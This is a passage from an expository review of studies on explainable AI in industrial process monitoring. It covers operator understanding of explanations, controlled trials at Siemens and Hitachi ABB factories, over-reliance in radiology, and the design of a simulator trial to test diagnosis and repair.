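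*PaAno* (2026) drops point adjustment, adds measures that do not depend on a threshold, and uses TSB-AD, a benchmark with corrected labels. Researchers who test localisation need to take the same care, because a rule that counts a success whenever the right sensor tops the list at any moment of a long anomaly would inflate the score of a random ranking, much as point adjustment inflates the score of a random detector.

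### What operators understand

A direct way to test whether people understand a model is to hide its output and ask them to predict it from the explanation. If they know why the model produces its outputs, their predictions should be close. Researchers call this forward simulation.

As part of the EXPLAIN project, Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (*Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, 2024) tested explanations of a forecasting model with 14 control-room operators from mining and pulp production. The operators used a dashboard that forecast an important process value and showed how heavily the model weighted each sensor. They first said aloud what they thought the dashboard showed. Then the researchers covered a new forecast with paper and asked the operators to point to where the curve would go.

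Of the 13 operators whose approach the paper describes, only four used the explanations. The others predicted the process as they do every day, by looking at their usual sensors. The paper does not report how accurate the operators' predictions were.

This problem affects the test as well as the explanations. When a model is accurate, predicting the process and predicting the model give the same answer, so the test can't show which one an operator understands. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend including a balance of correct and incorrect forecasts. The outdated twin of the cooling-water pump would be a good test case. Asked what the twin will forecast at 30 amperes, an operator who understands only the new pump will say 180 litres per minute, while one who also understands the twin will say 150.

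The sessions did reveal practical faults in the display. Operators with little knowledge of AI had trouble explaining what the sensor weights meant. All eight operators from the mine struggled to find the information they needed because the dashboard left out sensors they normally use, and it took several follow-up questions to discover this.

In *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of explanation at a Swedish pulp mill. The model forecast the Kappa value, a measure of the lignin left in the pulp, which should be about 30. One part of the screen showed how much weight the model gave each sensor. The other showed five past situations in which the Kappa value had stayed between 27 and 32. The paper calls these counterfactuals, but the system searched for similar cases with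 a good outcome rather than computing the smallest change that would bring the forecast into range. The operators already work by looking for such cases.

Of the five operators who tried it, four said that the two explanations together helped them most to understand the forecast. For deciding which adjustment to make, three chose the past cases alone and one chose both. All five rated their own understanding of the sensor weights 6 on a seven-point scale, and four gave the same rating for the past cases.

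Those high ratings are hard to trust because the prototype had some of the sensor names wrong. The researchers discovered this too late to correct it and told the operators to treat the screen as a mock-up. The operators could have understood what kind of chart they were looking at, but with the wrong sensor names they could not have understood why the model made that forecast. A questionnaire about how well people feel they understand something does not distinguish between these two kinds of understanding.

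A study from outside industry shows another gap, between understanding a plot and being willing to act on it. In *Explainable predictive process monitoring*, Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight business process specialists, four of whom also had expertise in predictive monitoring, for more than an hour each. The participants used attribution plots to make decisions in two invented settings, a hospital treating fractures and a bank closing accounts.

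These four found the plots easier to read but were more reluctant to recommend anything. They repeatedly pointed out that the plots showed correlations, not causes. One would not make any recommendation, and others wanted to leave the final word to a doctor or another expert in the field. The four without this expertise were more willing to decide, often drawing on their own knowledge of the setting. Because the study compares two groups of people, it does not show that the plots made anyone more cautious. Six of the eight also said that a general recommendation should depend on what the action would cost, which the plots did not show.

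The cautious experts were right by the standard of the leaking tank, but they would have scored lower in a trial that counted only how many people acted on an explanation.

Rizzi and colleagues also found people who made the correct decision for the wrong reason. One plot showed how the importance of each factor changed as a case went on. Four participants looked only at the last point, which happened to lead them to the right answer. In a plant, somebody might send a technician to the flow meter only because it comes first alphabetically. If the flow meter was at fault, a count of correct answers would include that decision.

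### Whether decisions improve

The best evidence that explanations can improve industrial decisions comes from a randomised experiment involving circuit boards at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment, which had preregistered hypotheses and a final sample of 48 employees with an average of nearly 14 years of experience.

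Each person had 35 minutes to approve or reject the boards in 200 photographs, 28 of which showed a defect. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI-computed quality score from 0 to 100. One group also saw a heatmap that marked where the AI detected a possible defect. Because both groups saw the same scores, any difference in their results must come from the heatmap or from chance.

| Result | Score only | Score and heatmap |
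|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Time per image | 5.01 s | 4.88 s |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on good and defective boards. The improvement of 7.7 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.3 to 12.0, so the effect is very probably real, but its size is uncertain. The improvement means finding about 26 of the 28 defects instead of 23, without taking longer.

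The AI alone reached 95.6 per cent. People who saw only the score did clearly worse than the AI, and people with the heatmap did slightly better. Much of the heatmap's value therefore came from stopping people from overruling a good model. This benefit would be smaller in a plant whose detector is often wrong.

Other differences make the result hard to apply to alarms. Workers can check a marked spot on a photograph in seconds because the evidence is on the screen, but checking a ranked sensor may take an hour and require a ladder. A defect stays in one place on the board, whereas a fault in a plant spreads through pipes and controllers. One board in seven was defective, which is more than the workers normally see. Senoner and colleagues say this probably had little effect on the comparison, since both groups saw the same images. But the study didn't test how people treat an explanation when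 nearly every alarm is false.

The heatmap marked deviations from a faultless product. Its nearest equivalent in a control room is the measured trend shown next to the expected one, which the Boxberg operators also liked. In a repeat of the test with untrained people recruited online, the heatmap improved accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as it did for the factory staff. It seems to have worked mainly by directing people's eyes to the right place, which takes much less expertise than finding the cause of a pressure drop.

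*Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) shares authors and a subject with the previous study but tested something different. At a Hitachi ABB chip factory in Switzerland, a model learned to predict yield, the proportion of working chips, from 3,614 measurements taken in 200 production steps across 1,197 batches. The researchers added up the Shapley values for each step to find which steps contributed most to the variation in yield. An implantation step, which adds impurities to the silicon, and an etching step stood out. For each of these, the model also indicated which available machine was associated with the best yield.

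The factory then split one new batch of 24 wafers into four equal groups and sent them through different machines. The company rescaled the yields to keep the real figures confidential.

| Implantation machine | Etching machine | Yield on the company's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | Worst | 38.2 |
| Best | Worst | 50.6 |
| Worst | Best | 85.7 |
| Best | Best | 86.0 |

Engineers then found plausible physical causes. The poor implantation machines shed particles, and the loading mechanism of one type of etching machine scratched the wafers. The company's usual correlation analysis had missed both steps when the same method later went to work on a second product, so the explanations revealed problems that people had overlooked. (There the two steps were both etching steps.)

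The experiment assigned wafers, not people, to different treatments, so it can't show whether engineers decide better with explanations than without. It does show that the explanation was true, in that acting on it improved the yield. The gap between the first and last rows overstates the practical gain, because the factory did not normally send every wafer through the worst machines. Compared with the average yield, the loss fell by 21.7 per cent. On the second product, the loss fell by 51.3 per cent after the change, but there was no control group, so something else may have contributed.

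Implantation's Shapley value was almost twice that of etching, but changing the etching machine helped far more. The Shapley values measured how much each step had contributed to past variation, and the factory had used its poor implantation machines more often. A maintenance team with time for only one repair needs to know what each repair would achieve, which these values don't measure.

The same procedure carries over well to alarms, although operators have less time and no archive of 1,197 completed batches. They can treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it by changing one thing. For the cooling-water pump, an operator could switch to the standby pump for ten minutes and see whether the residual disappears.

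### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation can make people trust advice they should reject, which researchers call over-reliance. The factory workers showed no sign of it and overruled more of the AI's errors when they had the heatmap. In a second experiment by the same researchers, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 X-rays, and the results were mixed.

With the heatmap, radiologists followed 82.1 per cent of the AI's correct predictions, compared with 72.4 per cent without it. But they overruled 50.8 per cent of its wrong predictions, compared with 57.7 per cent without the heatmap. Overall accuracy still improved by 4.7 points, because the AI was usually right. The study includes no significance test for the difference in overruling, so that difference may be due to chance.

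The benefit, if real, depends on how often the advice is right. The heatmap added 9.7 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.9 when it was wrong. If both kinds of error matter equally, the heatmap helps only when more than about 42 per cent of the advice is correct. The best detector tested by Fung and colleagues ranked the manipulated signal first in 39 per cent of the cases it detected. Choosing among 51 devices is a different task from judging an X-ray, so the exact threshold won't apply. But the comparison suggests that a display can be persuasive enough to do harm at today's localisation accuracy.

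Effects also vary between studies. In an earlier experiment cited in the radiology study, explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 points, perhaps because participants had also seen deliberately biased explanations and trusted the AI less. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found that people with AI did better than people without it in 76 of 87 comparisons, but that explanations and displays of uncertainty had both positive and negative effects. A plant whose staff do better with an AI therefore cannot assume that adding explanations will help further.

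### The Boxberg ratings and the localisation tests

All five operators interviewed by Dix and colleagues gave their top rating to the ring chart, which ranks sensors by reconstruction error. In the test by Fung and colleagues, a similar ranking usually put the wrong signal first.

Both results can be correct. The Boxberg operators have hundreds of signals to search, and a list with the right one in its top five about 60 per cent of the time is better than no list. The ring chart ranks signals by their total error over the whole anomaly, whereas Fung and colleagues used the errors at the moment of detection, when their rankings were often at their worst. An abrupt attack also produces different data from a coal mill that clogs over several days.

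Alternatively, the operators may have been unable to tell whether a chart was reliable. The seven practitioners who were shown error rates gave unreliable lists low ratings. People can judge from a demonstration whether a chart answers a question they have, but they need a record of its successes and failures to judge whether the answer is right.

Boxberg could compile such a record with little effort from its stored data and logbook. An engineer could take past anomalies whose repair is on record, compute the ring chart for each, and count how often a sensor on the repaired equipment was among the top five. Someone who has not seen the charts should match the log entries to the sensors, because it is easy to find a connection after the fact. Until a plant has done this, it should treat a high rating as a reason to test a display further, not to install it.

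### A trial of diagnosis and repair

Checking the chart against past records would show whether it is accurate, but finding out whether it helps anyone requires a trial with people. A training simulator is the best place for that trial because the organisers know every fault and mistakes can't cause a real accident.

Each operator would work through 20 cases of up to ten minutes, ten with the explanation and ten without. Half the operators would get the explanation for the first ten cases and half for the last ten, so that neither practice nor an easy set of cases could favour one display. Both displays would show the same alarms and trends. The mix of cases matters most:

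| Kind of case | Number | What the explanation names | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty equipment | 6 | The faulty part | Repair it |
| Faulty equipment | 4 | A healthy part | Find and repair the real fault |
| Faulty sensor | 4 | The sensor | Clean or recalibrate it |
| Outdated twin | 3 | A healthy part | Leave the plant alone and report the twin |
| Fault that triggers no alarm | 3 | Nothing | Notice it in the trends |

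Each set of ten would contain a similar mix. The explanation is wrong for seven of the 17 alarms, which is close to the error rate of the better localisation methods with a list of five. A trial that used only correct explanations would miss over-reliance. The cases without an alarm test whether people who have come to depend on the display stop watching the plant.

The organisers would record three main results:

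- **Diagnosis time.** The fairest figure is the percentage of faults correctly diagnosed within two, five and ten minutes. Average time alone would reward quick wrong answers.
- **Correct repairs.** This is the percentage of cases in which the first action is the correct one. Needless shutdowns and repairs to healthy parts count separately, because they cost different amounts.
- **Missed faults.** These include faults without an alarm and real alarms that the operator dismissed.

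A few extra questions would show where an explanation failed to help. In some cases, asking the operator to predict how the anomaly score would change if the flow reading rose by 30 litres per minute would test her understanding of the model. Asking her to state her reason before acting would keep a lucky guess from counting as a correct diagnosis. If the explanations were true and the operators understood them but repaired no more faults, the designers would know that a better attribution method would not solve the problem.

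The trial would need about 150 cases with each display, or 15 operators, to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in correct first actions from 60 to 75 per cent. Thirty operators would be safer, because the cases one person handles are not independent. Even 30 operators would provide only 45 cases without an alarm for each display, enough to detect a difference of about 30 percentage points but nothing smaller. Assessing missed faults would require more operators or a separate test.

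A simulator cannot reproduce a night shift in which nothing happens for six hours, so a plant could follow up by showing the explanation only in alternate months and recording each repair. But at one fault a month, recording 300 faults would take 25 years, so this only works if many plants with similar equipment pool their records.
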